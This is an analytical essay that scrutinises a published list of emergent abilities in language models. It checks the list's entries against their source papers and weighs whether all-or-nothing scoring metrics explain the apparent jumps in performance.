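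| Task | Model credited by Wei | Chinchilla 70B | Gopher 280B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proverbs | PaLM 540B | 82.4% | 57.6% |
| Logical sequence | PaLM 540B | 64.1% | 36.4% |
| Logical fallacy detection | PaLM 540B | 72.1% | 58.9% |
| Metaphor boolean | PaLM 62B | 93.1% | 59.3% |
| Odd one out | PaLM 62B | 70.9% | 32.5% |

These results also cast doubt on the credits themselves. Wei and colleagues say that a task in the PaLM class was near-random "for all previous models". But Hoffmann and colleagues published Chinchilla's results in March 2022, a month before the PaLM paper, and its score of 82.4% on English proverbs is well above chance. Guessing averages at most 50% on any test with at least two options and one right answer. Chinchilla scored above 60% on seven of the 25 tasks that Wei credits to the largest PaLM (own count), with less than a quarter of that model's compute. The annotators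 evidently compared PaLM only with GPT-3 and LaMDA.

The comparison is limited because some BIG-bench tasks are short, and Hoffmann and colleagues may have used a different number of solved examples in the prompt. The seven tasks may still be emergent, since smaller Chinchilla models may have failed them. But the scores do show that the model size next to these entries is too high. Wei and colleagues write that emergence should probably be viewed as a function of many correlated variables, which the post can't show because it lists only one model name per task.

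### How many separate findings there are

Counting MMLU as one ability would cut the list to 87 entries and raise BIG-bench's share from 49% to 77%. Counting BIG-bench as one ability too would leave only 21 entries. The list could also have been longer, because the 134 BIG-bench tasks that remained after Ye and colleagues filtered the results contained 313 subtasks, each of which could have had its own entry.

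There is a reasonable case for counting MMLU subjects separately. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the benchmark to reveal a model's blind spots, which an average can hide. The largest GPT-3 averaged 43.9%, but it scored 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry. Each subject also has more questions than most exams for people. If the aim is to describe what a model knows, a single entry for MMLU is too coarse.

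The case against counting the subjects separately is that they all use the same format and the same four answer letters, so the model must connect its knowledge to the right letter in each one. A model that knows the answers but can't make that connection will score near chance in every subject. Once a larger model can make it, scores will rise together in all the subjects where it has some knowledge, and one new skill will produce dozens of entries.

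An early result is consistent with this. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, a family of models trained further on other question-answering datasets. They matched its written answers to the options, so it did not need to choose a letter. The 11-billion-parameter version averaged 48.9%, more than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the smallest version, with 60 million parameters, averaged 29.3%. The additional training may have taught UnifiedQA more than the format, so the comparison can't separate knowledge from familiarity with the test. But the result makes it hard to argue that the knowledge itself requires a model of GPT-3's size.

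The breakdown by field partly supports both views. Wei and colleagues found that the curves for all four fields had similar shapes, which suggests a common cause. But the jumps were largest in the humanities and social sciences and smallest in science and mathematics. Five of the six subjects missing from the list are in science and mathematics, and GPT-3 had already struggled with subjects that require calculation. What a model has learned clearly affects how far its score rises. However, Wei's opening question was whether emergence is rare, and 51 subjects that mostly jump between the same two models are much weaker evidence on that question than 51 unrelated tests would be.

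BIG-bench is more varied, but its entries also overlap. Three of the 67 tasks are about proverbs, three are about metaphors, two use the phonetic alphabet and two are in Persian (own count). Both BIG-bench and MMLU have an entry on logical fallacies.

Ye and colleagues provide a more systematic test of how much the tasks have in common. They trained a small neural network to predict a model's score from its family, its size, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. They measured success with *R*², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain:

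*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *y* is the actual score, *ŷ* the predicted one and *ȳ* the average score. Perfect predictions give an *R*² of 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. When the researchers hid a random selection of results, *R*² was above 0.95. In a harder test, the network predicted a model family's scores on tasks for which it had seen none of that family's results, and *R*² fell to 0.86. That is still high, so a new family's scores on some tasks, together with older families' results, can be used to predict its scores on the rest fairly well. The researchers also found eight subtasks that were as useful for this purpose as BIG-bench Hard, a well-known selection of 24.

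The tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent were only slightly harder to predict in the random test, with an *R*² of 0.94 against 0.95 for the others. Modified arithmetic was among the five most predictable tasks. Ye and colleagues think the network's training data included the same jump in another model family, or with a different number of examples, which let the network predict that it would happen again. Their data exclude subtasks with fewer than 100 questions, so the result does not cover very short tests such as logical arguments.

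This does not refute the claim that nobody could have foreseen the jumps, because a forecaster in 2020 had no results from other model families to learn from. When Ye and colleagues withheld all the results of the largest GPT-3 or the largest PaLM, prediction remained difficult. In some of the harder tests, the network also predicted jumps on tasks where the models never improved.

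## The seven single tasks and the twelve prompting methods

The other 19 entries come from individual papers, so each has its own test and prompt, and often its own measure of success. Seven of them are single tasks. Three come from the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), and two from the Gopher paper, *Scaling Language Models* by Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021). One comes from a 2022 paper by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick on whether language models can connect words to a simulated space, and one from Google's 2022 paper on PaLM.

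| Task | Source | Model credited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | Brown and colleagues | GPT-3 13B | 80.2% and 94.2% for GPT-3 175B, under 10% for 13B |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | Brown and colleagues | GPT-3 175B | 25–26% with four digits, 9–10% with five |
| Word denoising | Brown and colleagues | GPT-3 13B | 27.3% |
| Toxicity classification | Rae and colleagues | Gopher 7.1B | clearly better than guessing only for Gopher 280B |
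| TruthfulQA | Rae and colleagues | Gopher 280B | more than 20 points above chance |
| Grounded conceptual mappings | Patel and Pavlick | GPT-3 175B | above chance only for the largest model |
| Word in Context | PaLM paper | PaLM 540B | above chance only for the largest model |

Wei credits one model with three-digit arithmetic and another with five-digit arithmetic, though each got fewer than one in ten of those sums right. Each score is the share of 2,000 random sums for which the model wrote exactly the right number. Critics of the list later attacked this scoring rule.

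The list also seems to credit toxicity classification to too small a model, the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher. The task is to identify toxic online comments, meaning those rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Rae and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. With 20 solved examples, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher reached about 0.76, still well below classifiers built for the purpose. The smaller models, including the 7.1-billion-parameter one, did about as well as guessing or worse, so the entry should probably name the 280-billion-parameter model. For some of the PaLM entries, the listed size was too high.

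In the grounded mapping task, the model reads a grid written as text and must match a concept, such as a compass direction, to positions in it. According to Wei and colleagues, only the largest GPT-3 model beat chance.

Word denoising means restoring a word after someone has put a random symbol between each pair of letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". These are the scores for every size of GPT-3, with 100 solved examples in the prompt:

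| GPT-3 parameters | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words restored | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 6.6% | 11.0% | 27.3% | 67.2% |

The curve has no flat stretch after the two smallest models. The test had 10,000 words, so even the 1.3-billion-parameter model, at 4.2%, restored about 420 of them, while random guessing would restore almost none. Brown and colleagues described progress on their word puzzles as generally smooth.

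Wei lists the entry as "leveraging few-shot examples for word denoising", which suggests that he meant the gain from being given more examples. But that gain also grew gradually with model size. Going from one solved example to 100 added 5 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter model, 8 points at 6.7 billion and 21 points at 13 billion (own calculations). On either reading, this is one of the weakest entries on the list.

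Results can depend heavily on the version of a test. Brown and colleagues also rotated the letters of words, turning "inevitably" into "lyinevitab". Given 100 examples, the GPT-3 models improved gradually with size, from 4.6% to 37.9%. Wei and colleagues classed the BIG-bench task "cycled letters", apparently the same puzzle, as flat. The number of examples can't fully explain the difference, because the largest GPT-3 model solved 21.7% with only one. The BIG-bench version may use harder words or a less helpful prompt.

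### Word in Context

In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gives 50%. The largest GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 solved examples, and Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings without success. GPT-3 reached about 55% on the development set, the part of the data that researchers use before the final test, but Wei and colleagues note that this result did not depend on model size and disappeared on the final test.

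Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was weak on other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suggested that the cause might be that GPT-3 processes text from left to right. Its representation of each word can draw only on the words before it, so its representation of the first sentence can't draw on the second. They also mentioned that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word rather than to repair damaged text. They thought it would be promising to build a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size, in which the representation of each word can draw on the words on both sides.

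PaLM reads from left to right, as GPT-3 and Chinchilla do, but its 540-billion-parameter version beat chance on Word in Context, where the largest versions of the other two had failed. Wei and colleagues present this as a case where experts attributed a failure to a model's design and more scale overcame it. The PaLM models were all trained on the same amount of text, and the score jumped between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters.

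The case shows that reading from left to right is not an absolute barrier. It doesn't show that Brown and colleagues were wrong to suspect it, since they offered the idea only as a possible explanation and a bidirectional model might have succeeded at a much smaller size. BERT-Large, a bidirectional model with roughly 300 million parameters, had already scored 69.6% on the same test after further training on the task. PaLM has about 1,800 times as many parameters (own calculation). The ability to do the task from a prompt with a single solved example therefore first appeared with the largest PaLM, but far smaller models could already compare the senses of a word if they were trained to do it.

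The same distinction applies to a result that Wei could have listed but didn't. Rae and colleagues tested the Gopher family on RACE, a set of English reading exams for Chinese schools in which each question has four options. On the high school exam, the models with 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters scored 27.2%, 26.0% and 30.6%, and the 280-billion-parameter Gopher scored 71.6%. Few entries on the list show a bigger jump. But ALBERT, a model with 223 million parameters, had already passed 90% after training on the exam's questions. Rae and colleagues caution that such training may teach a model to exploit statistical quirks in a dataset, so ALBERT's higher score doesn't necessarily mean it reads better.

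Another candidate is a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues report that every GPT-3 model except the largest scored almost exactly at chance on it. That result and RACE both come from papers that Wei used, so the list was incomplete even for its own sources.

### Two verdicts on TruthfulQA

Larger models can do worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, because a model that has learned more from human writing has also learned more human errors. Rae and colleagues report that larger models appeared to do worse in the GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J and T5 families. In the Gopher family, performance improved from 1.4 billion parameters upwards, and the largest model was the first to do significantly better than guessing on the multiple-choice version.

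The BIG-bench appendix to the 2022 paper, by contrast, lists the test among those on which models beat chance but size made no consistent difference. The annotators labeled tasks using the scores of GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM, so a jump in Gopher's score could not have affected the label, which explains part of the conflict.

But a difference in models doesn't explain everything. In the graph that supports the entry, GPT-3 stays at chance at every size, whereas the appendix label implies that some models did better than chance. Perhaps LaMDA and PaLM did so at every size, or perhaps BIG-bench used a different version of the test.

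TruthfulQA has a multiple-choice version and a version in which the model writes its own answers. When it writes its own answers, a model can avoid errors by being evasive, because an answer such as "I don't know" isn't false. It can't do this when it has to choose an option. Written answers also have no obvious chance level, and whoever scores them has to decide what counts as true.

Multiple-choice tests can also be scored in different ways. For their BIG-bench results, Rae and colleagues added up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each option and took the option with the highest total as the model's choice. This method tends to favor shorter options because they have fewer tokens. Asking the model for a letter avoids this problem but, as with MMLU, rewards models that have learned the format. In some datasets, the number of options varies between questions, so the chance level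 does too. Rae and colleagues found that scores tracked model size slightly better after they subtracted each question's chance level.

Solved examples in the prompt could matter even more on this test than on others. A few trick questions with true answers show the model that it should avoid the popular mistake. Without these examples, it may continue the text in the most common way.

None of this shows which difference mattered, but the entry "TruthfulQA (Gopher 280B)" is a result about one model family and one version of the test. It is not evidence that language models in general become truthful at 280 billion parameters.

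### What the twelve methods do

Wei introduces the last twelve entries as few-shot prompting strategies that work only in sufficiently large models, but the description fits some of them only loosely. Instruction tuning, the scratchpad and the differentiable search index all involve further training, which changes the model. Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting uses no solved examples, so it isn't few-shot. Self-consistency changes how the user arrives at a final answer, but not the prompt.

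| Method | Model credited | What it does | What it has to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | FLAN 68B | trains the model further on tasks phrased as instructions | the same model without this training |
| Scratchpad | LaMDA 40M | trains the model to write out each step of a calculation | going straight to the answer |
| Open-book fact checking | Gopher 7B | supplies evidence along with the claim | the claim alone |
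| Chain-of-thought prompting | LaMDA 68B | shows worked solutions in the prompt, so that the model writes its own steps | solved examples with answers only |
| Differentiable search index | T5 11B | stores documents in the model's parameters | search with a separate index |
| Self-consistency | LaMDA 68B | samples many chains of thought and takes the most common answer | a single chain |
| Explanations in the prompt | Gopher 280B | adds an explanation to each solved example | the same examples without explanations |
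| Least-to-most prompting | GPT-3 175B | works through a hard problem in stages | tackling the whole problem at once |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | GPT-3 175B | adds "Let's think step-by-step" to the question | the question alone |
| Calibration via P(True) | Anthropic 52B | asks the model how likely its own answer is to be true | the probabilities of the answer options |
| Multilingual chain of thought | PaLM 62B | applies chain-of-thought prompting to maths problems in under-represented languages | answers without steps |
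| Ask-me-anything prompting | GPT-Neo 6B | combines the results of several prompts | a single prompt |

Wei and colleagues plot the comparison for instruction tuning, the scratchpad, chain-of-thought prompting and P(True), and Rae and colleagues plot it for fact checking. In the other rows, the last column gives the ordinary alternative to the method.

The credited models range from 40 million to 280 billion parameters, a factor of 7,000. The smallest figure is approximate, because the 2022 paper's table of models lists no LaMDA with 40 million parameters. The model whose training compute matches the figure given for the scratchpad has 57 million.

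Fact checking shows how little readers may learn about a task from its entry in this group. The model has to say whether a claim is supported, refuted or impossible to settle with the information available. When Rae and colleagues gave Gopher only the claim, accuracy rose steadily with size, so the task was not emergent. When they supplied the evidence, going from 7.1 to 280 billion parameters brought only a small further gain. Size helped mainly in telling supported claims from refuted ones, not in telling refuted claims from those that lacked evidence. They interpreted this to mean that larger models did better because they knew more facts.

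Four of the twelve methods are chain-of-thought prompting or additions to it, so the twelve are not all independent discoveries either. Self-consistency, for example, takes a vote among chains of thought, so it can do little to help a model whose chains are usually wrong. Wei lists both self-consistency and chain-of-thought prompting under the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA. On the other hand, Wei has one entry for chain-of-thought prompting where the 2022 paper has separate rows for maths word problems and for StrategyQA, a test of questions that take several steps to answer.

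### Chain-of-thought prompting

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next token. The smallest version of GPT-3 has 12 layers and the largest has 96. Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem requiring *l* sequential steps might need a model whose number of layers is at least proportional to *l*. This is one intuitive reason why small models might fail at such problems.

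Chain-of-thought prompting can get around the limit. Each intermediate result the model writes down becomes part of its input for the next pass through the layers, so the model can spread a long calculation over many tokens. But a mistake in an early step also becomes part of the input, which may be why small models did worse with the method than without it.

The threshold of about 10²³ FLOP on maths word problems comes from the LaMDA family of models. In their article for Stanford HAI, Wei and Bommasani put it ten times lower, at 10²² FLOP. The higher figure is more likely to be right because it agrees with the 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP that the 2022 paper gives for the model it credits with the ability.

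A related method, explanations in the prompt, puts an explanation after the answer in each solved example. The model then answers before it writes any explanation of its own, so it can't use the explanation as working space. Any benefit must come from what it learns about the task from the examples. Wei lists this method under the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which is four times the size at which chain-of-thought prompting began to help LaMDA. The two figures come from different model families and tasks, so they don't show that one method inherently needs a larger model.

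The scratchpad rests on the same idea as chain-of-thought prompting, but its developers trained the model to write out the steps instead of showing it a few examples in a prompt. It helped with eight-digit addition in a model with 1,700 times fewer parameters than the LaMDA model that Wei lists for chain-of-thought prompting (own calculation). Some of that difference must be because addition is much more regular than word problems. Still, the result shows that small models can benefit from working step by step if they have had suitable training, even though they couldn't learn to do it from a prompt.

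### Instruction tuning and the falling threshold

Instruction tuning aims to make a model follow instructions for tasks it hasn't seen before, without solved examples in the prompt. The list's entry for it comes from the FLAN experiments, where it lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Learning the training tasks may use up a small model's capacity and make it worse at other tasks.

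Even for the original recipe, instruction tuning may have begun to help anywhere between 8 billion and 68 billion parameters. Wei gives the threshold as 68 billion, but Wei and colleagues mention no result between those two sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model took about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and the 68-billion-parameter model about 1.3 × 10²³, nearly twenty times as much.

Other methods soon produced similar behaviour in smaller models. A group led by Victor Sanh used T5 models with 11 billion parameters. FLAN, like GPT-3, is a decoder-only model, which reads from left to right and predicts the next token. T5 has an encoder, which reads the whole input in both directions, and a separate decoder, which writes the output. Wei and colleagues note that encoder-decoder models typically perform better than decoder-only models after further training. The architecture affected how large a model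 had to be to show the behaviour, as it did with Word in Context.

InstructGPT, from OpenAI, lowered the size again. OpenAI combined further training on examples with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kinds they prefer. Human raters preferred outputs from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from much larger models on a broad range of uses.

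Going from 68 billion to 1.3 billion parameters is a 52-fold reduction (own calculation), and all three results were public by early 2022, several months before Wei compiled his list. However, the FLAN and InstructGPT results measure different things. The FLAN threshold concerns scores on unseen benchmark tasks, while the InstructGPT result concerns which answers people liked. A small model could please raters by being clear and staying on topic and still fail many of FLAN's test tasks. The T5 result, a sixfold reduction, is closer to a like-for-like comparison.

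### Calibration via P(True)

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it rates as 70% likely to be right are right about 70% of the time. The usual way to measure confidence on a multiple-choice question is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the options. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, instead had the model propose an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true".

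They had models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. P(True) was better than the standard measure only with the largest. The last step in size raised training compute just over fourfold, so the jump is easier to place than Chinchilla's jumps on MMLU, where the gap between models was much wider. (The 2022 paper's table of models gives the largest model a tenth of its real training compute, apparently through a slip in the exponent. The parameters and tokens in the same row imply 2.65 × 10²³ FLOP.)

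This entry compares two ways of measuring a model's confidence. The new method's advantage over the standard one appeared at 52 billion parameters. Smaller models could still have been reasonably well calibrated by the standard method.

### Why the sizes are not requirements

A result such as FLAN's shows only that the method failed at 8 billion parameters and worked at 68 billion with a particular architecture, training data and procedure. InstructGPT used a different procedure, so its result does not contradict FLAN's. Wei and colleagues wrote that they did not mean to claim that any specific scale was necessary. They named lower thresholds as a goal, because researchers without access to huge models could then study the same abilities.

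The T5 and InstructGPT results refute the stronger claim that no model below 68 billion parameters can benefit from instruction tuning. Some of Wei's less technical writing is easy to read as making this claim. He and Bommasani told readers of Stanford HAI that smaller models could not use these strategies successfully, and the list gives one model and size for each method without mentioning the recipe.

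## Whether the scoring metrics produced the jumps

Most entries on the list use a scoring rule that gives an answer full credit or none. A sum with one wrong digit gets the same score as nonsense, and a model receives no credit for ranking the right option a close second. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such rules can make steady improvement in the models look like a sudden rise in the scores.

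The idea that scoring metrics produced the jumps was not new. The BIG-bench paper had reported that cross-entropy loss could improve smoothly on tasks where accuracy jumped, and Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that exact string match might hide a build-up of small improvements. The dispute is about how many of the 137 entries the metrics explain, and how much it matters where they do.

### Exact string match

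If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, independently of the other tokens, it gets a whole answer of *L* tokens right with probability *p*ᴸ. For ten-token answers, raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the share of correct answers from 0.6% to 10.7%. The smaller step from 0.8 to 0.95 increases it to 59.9%.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect *p* to model size through the loss. Within a model family, the loss per token tends to fall as a power of the number of parameters *N*:

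loss = (*N*/*c*)ᵅ

Here *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss is the negative logarithm of *p*, so *p* = exp(−loss), and the share of fully correct answers is about exp(−*L* × loss). The next table applies this to ten-token answers from an imaginary model family whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size (own illustration).

| Parameters | Loss per token | Tokens right | Whole answers right | Wrong tokens per answer |
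|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 13.5% | 1.8 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 36.8% | 1.0 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 60.7% | 0.5 |

A developer who trained only the 1-billion and 100-billion versions would see the score go from 2% to 37%, even though nothing special happens to these models at any size. A short test can also lead readers to conclude that a model lacks the ability altogether. The smallest model gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions.

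The formula assumes that all tokens are equally hard and that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that neither is true, and the arithmetic results of Brown and colleagues show how much this can matter. The largest GPT-3 model got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, which implies about 93% accuracy per digit if each digit is one token. At that rate, it should have got about 75% of four-digit sums and 69% of five-digit sums right (own calculations), but it got only 25–26% and 9–10%. Each digit was evidently harder to get right in longer sums. The formula therefore shows that steady progress can look like a jump, but we can't use it to determine how much of a particular jump it explains.

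### Multiple choice

On a multiple-choice question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% changes the mark from zero to one. But a test score is an average over many questions, and there is no obvious reason for the probabilities to all cross 50% at the same model size.

This could happen if small models have a fixed preference for one answer letter, as GPT-3's MMLU results suggest. For example, a test might have options A and B, each correct half the time, and a small model might give A a probability of 75% whatever the question (own illustration). Each larger model multiplies the odds of the right answer by 1.5. The Brier score in the last column is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, averaged over the questions. Lower is better, and a model that always gives both options 50% gets 0.25.

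| Model | Probability of right answer if it is A | If it is B | Average | Score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 0.31 |
| Second | 82% | 33% | 58% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Third | 87% | 43% | 65% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Largest | 91% | 53% | 72% | 100% | 0.11 |

The score stays at chance for three models and then doubles, although every model knows more than the one before.

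If the small model had no preference for A and its probabilities fell randomly just above or below 50%, even a slight gain in the right option's probability would turn some wrong answers into right ones, and the score would start rising at once. A long flat stretch at chance could therefore mean either that the models have learned nothing that separates right options from wrong ones or that a bias is hiding what they have learned. The average probability of the right option can help tell these apart, because if a bias like the one in the table is responsible, the average rises above chance before the score does.

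### Re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3, which they could query themselves. In March 2023, OpenAI offered it in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers had each model multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Scores on the longer answers jumped as model size increased when the metric was exact string match.

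They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Under this metric, the models improved steadily with size. Because the outputs were identical, the difference between the two graphs must come from the metric.

They also generated more test questions and found that every model, including the smallest, scored above chance even under exact string match. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer.

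This is good evidence for two arithmetic tasks, but it comes from only four models, which do not include the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 that Wei credits with three-digit arithmetic. Edit distance can also improve for reasons that have little to do with adding. A model that has learned to reply with a number of the right length needs fewer corrections than one that replies with a sentence, even if both are guessing.

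In separate experiments, the researchers created jumps on purpose. They trained small image-recognition networks whose accuracy rose smoothly with size. When they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a set correctly, the curve became sharp. They also produced a jump in networks that compress and rebuild images, by counting only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cut-off. The researchers knew of no earlier reports of such jumps in computer vision. The experiments show that a metric alone can produce a jump, but they don't establish whether that happened for the abilities on the list.

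### How many emergent tasks use these metrics

Google's and DeepMind's models were not open to outside queries at the time, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-bench results. They looked for jumps with an emergence score taken from BIG-bench's authors. If *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the scores of the models in order of size, it is

± (max *y* − min *y*) / √median((*yᵢ* − *yᵢ*₋₁)²)

with a plus sign if the best model is larger than the worst. Six models scoring 0, 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 get an emergence score of 5, while six scoring 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 40 get 39 (own calculations). Of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench's task authors preferred, at most five showed possible emergence.

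A high emergence score only suggests a jump, so the researchers also used hand-made labels, for which they cite Wei's list of 137. By those labels, emergent abilities appeared under four of the 39 metrics, and multiple choice grade and exact string match accounted for more than 92% of them. The list doesn't include each task's metric, so they presumably looked that up in BIG-bench. If they counted each of the 67 tasks once, that share corresponds to 62 tasks (own calculation).

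The 92% figure means little unless we know how often BIG-bench uses these metrics in general. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) gives a partial answer, because it selected a clean subset of the benchmark for an unrelated purpose. It started with 212 tasks and removed those that were not in JSON format, had several subtasks, had fewer than 150 examples or lacked human scores for comparison. That left 67 tasks, which is coincidentally also the number of emergent ones. Of these, 57 (85%) used multiple choice or exact match.

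If 85% of the 210 tasks that Wei and colleagues classified use the two metrics, about 35% of the tasks with those metrics were emergent, compared with about 16% of the others (own calculations). The difference is in the direction that Schaeffer and colleagues predicted, but it is far smaller than the 92% figure suggests, and the 16% figure is based on only five emergent tasks. The true share of tasks using the two metrics may be below 85%, because tasks in other file formats probably use custom metrics more often, and the difference would then be larger.

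The count of four metrics out of 39 is even less informative. Many of the 39 seem to have been written for one or two tasks, judging by names such as "gender minority bias score". A metric that hardly any task uses has few chances to show emergence.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that anyone who looks at enough combinations of task, metric and model family will find some jumps by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000, and most tasks use only a few metrics. The concern is still reasonable, especially for short tests.

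Schaeffer and colleagues made more cautious claims in the published version of their paper than in the preprint, and the later wording fits their evidence better. In the preprint, they wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the published version, they wrote that it was "possibly responsible for some" of them and accepted that other abilities might really appear abruptly.

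### What the 2022 paper had already tested

Wei and colleagues had examined the loss on six BIG-bench tasks that they considered emergent for LaMDA. On all six, the loss improved even where the score was at chance, which meant that the small models were making progress that the score didn't measure. If the loss had stayed flat there, it would have meant that the small models were not getting better at the task at all.

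This supports Schaeffer and colleagues, but not completely. On the three tasks where the model writes its own answer, the loss also had an "elbow", a point where it began to improve faster, at the same model size as the jump in the score. Loss is a continuous measure, so exact string match can't have created the elbow, but the training data might have. According to the table of models in the 2022 paper, LaMDA models with between 1 and 29 billion parameters all trained on about 130 to 140 billion tokens, while the 69-billion-parameter model trained on 292 billion. The elbow appears where the amount of text more than doubles, assuming the table describes the models behind these scores.

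For the other three tasks, which were multiple choice, the researchers also looked at the incorrect options. As models grew, the average log-probability rose for both correct and incorrect options. Both can rise, even though the probabilities add up to one, when models become less extreme. A model that gives one of two options 90% and the other 10%, regardless of which is right, has an average log-probability of −1.20 for both the correct and the incorrect option. A model that always gives each option 50% has a higher average, −0.69, for both (own calculation), yet neither model identifies the correct option better than chance. Wei and colleagues found that the averages for correct and incorrect options separated only at a certain scale, where the score also rose substantially.

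They also used every metric that BIG-bench provided to re-score three tasks with written answers. These metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlap with the reference answer, and BLEURT, a neural network trained to judge the quality of text. All three tasks still showed a jump, so they concluded that the lack of partial credit did not fully explain the jumps.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE are sharp metrics too. BLEU checks for matching sequences of up to four words and multiplies the results, so a perfect three-word answer, which contains no four-word sequence, scores zero. In their simulations, a small rise in the error rate per token caused a steep fall in both metrics. Partial credit alone therefore does not guarantee a smooth curve, which weakens the 2022 test considerably. However, they offer no similar analysis of BLEURT.

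### The objection to the Brier score

For multiple-choice tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, a continuous metric. They took BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's multiple choice grade jumped and found that the jumps disappeared when they plotted the Brier score instead.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a better grasp of the task. In their example, a test has four options, each correct equally often. A model that always gives the first option 100% averages a Brier score of 1.5, summing the squared errors over all four options, while a model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. Lower scores are better, but neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model has done better than guessing.

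Du and colleagues then reread the published LaMDA graph, which covers two tasks with two options, one with four and one with five. They infer from the size of the numbers that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. Guessing would then score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five. By these baselines, only the largest LaMDA did better than guessing on any of the tasks. The smooth part of the curve may therefore show small models becoming less overconfident.

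This doesn't prove that the small models had no ability at the tasks, because an overconfident model can have a bad Brier score and still pick the right option more often than chance. But the 2022 analysis of correct and incorrect options supports the same conclusion without this weakness.

Du and colleagues make a similar objection to a 2023 study by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, which found that the probability of the correct option rose smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. A model can make the correct option more probable just by learning what answers to such questions look like, but this makes the wrong options more probable too. Xia and colleagues had seen this themselves, and the probabilities of the correct and wrong options separated only late in training.

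Du and colleagues also trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training, using MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Accuracy stayed at chance until the loss on the training text had fallen to a certain level, and the probability the models gave to the correct option began to rise at the same point. The Brier score had been improving before then, but only towards the level expected from guessing.

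If a preference for one letter had been hiding steady progress, the probability of the correct option should have risen before accuracy did. It didn't, so the metric explanation fails on MMLU for these models. The result is directly relevant to the 51 MMLU entries, though it comes from other models and tracks progress through training instead of model size.

### Wei's reply

Wei answered the critics in his follow-up post of May 2023. He accepted that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric but argued that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but any partial credit for it would be arbitrary and wouldn't help measure whether the model can add.

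He thought a smooth metric would be very valuable if it made emergence predictable. Researchers could measure the loss of several small models, extrapolate it to a large one, and convert the result into an exact-match score. He had seen no substantial evidence that this worked.

He also argues that some tasks have no smooth alternative metric. On transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink. In some published results, performance also gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. This last point is strong because exact string match can't turn steady progress per token into a decline, since *p*ᴸ rises whenever *p* does, and neither can edit distance.

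Another complaint was that the graphs exaggerate jumps by plotting model size on a logarithmic axis. Wei redrew GPT-3's results on modified arithmetic with a linear axis, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained. The 13-billion model used only 1.9 times as much training compute as the 7-billion one (own calculation), one of the smallest compute gaps for any ability on the list. However, the task is scored by exact match, so the metric could still have produced the spike.

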